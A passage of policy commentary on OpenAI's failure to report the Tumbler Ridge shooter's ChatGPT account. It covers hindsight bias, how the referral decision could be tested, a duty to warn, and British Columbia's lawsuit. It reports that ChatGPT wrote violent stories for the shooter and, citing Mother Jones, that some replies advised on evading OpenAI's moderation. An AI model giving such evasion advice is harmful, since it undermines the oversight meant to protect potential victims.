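The Tumbler Ridge shooter may have resembled more than one of these people. *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) describes a lawsuit's claims that the shooter told ChatGPT about violent thoughts in spring 2025 and that it wrote violent stories for her. If so, a reviewer who saw only the stories could have taken her for a writer. A fictional setting should therefore not be enough to clear someone who has confessed to violent thoughts elsewhere.

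### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. It can affect anyone who reads the shooter's messages today knowing what she did. The reviewers in June 2025 had to judge the messages without that knowledge, and presumably had other disturbing accounts to consider. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is subject to the same bias, because OpenAI applied the new criteria to it after learning the outcome.

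If the press reports are right, though, hindsight can't explain everything, because some employees wanted to call the police eight months before anyone knew how the case would end. How much credit they deserve depends on how often they wanted to report other users. Asking for a referral in five cases that year would show good judgement, but if they asked in 500 cases, it would mainly show that they favoured a lower threshold.

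OpenAI could fairly test its decision not to report her by taking the accounts it banned for violence in mid-2025, removing identifying details, and asking outside threat assessors which ones they would report. If they picked hers and nine others out of 1,000, the decision was a bad mistake, but if they picked hers and 400 others, it was defensible despite the terrible result.

Court documents can't replace such a test. On 3 December a judge refused to let OpenAI keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed, so the public can now read parts of them in the complaints. But readers can't compare them with the conversations of similar users who never hurt anyone, because those remain private. Each side also has reason to choose the extracts that most help its case. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and its own count of refusals leaves out what ChatGPT said when it did answer.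 Bot Mutiny mentions a Mother Jones finding that some of those answers included advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation systems.

### Is there a duty to warn?

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province wants money to cover its recovery costs, including a new school, and an order forcing OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police, but the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

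An apology doesn't establish a legal duty. On 7 December, OpenAI asked for the lawsuits over the shooting to be dismissed, arguing that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The distinction has some merit, because a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only text. But the therapist's duty would be a poor guide to policy. Someone who plans to attack a crowd may never name a victim, so a duty limited to identifiable people could leave out many of the deadliest attacks.

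In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, written before the province filed its suit, the lawyer kylaleelawyer explains that Canadian law can require someone who creates or controls a danger to warn the people it foreseeably threatens. No Canadian court has decided whether this duty applies to an AI company that identifies a dangerous user. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the failure to warn caused the deaths, which is difficult when the police already knew about the shooter.

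The same post argues that British Columbia should pass a law requiring companies to report such threats, which would be faster than a lawsuit. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for national rules with clear reporting thresholds. A law would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest in it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people now checking the safety systems are those who profit from them.

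But legislators would still have to choose a threshold, and they would find it just as hard to tell the novelist, the teenager and the planner apart. A law that punished companies only for staying silent would encourage them to report any user they were unsure about. The law could discourage this by requiring companies to publish how many of their referrals led to no further action.
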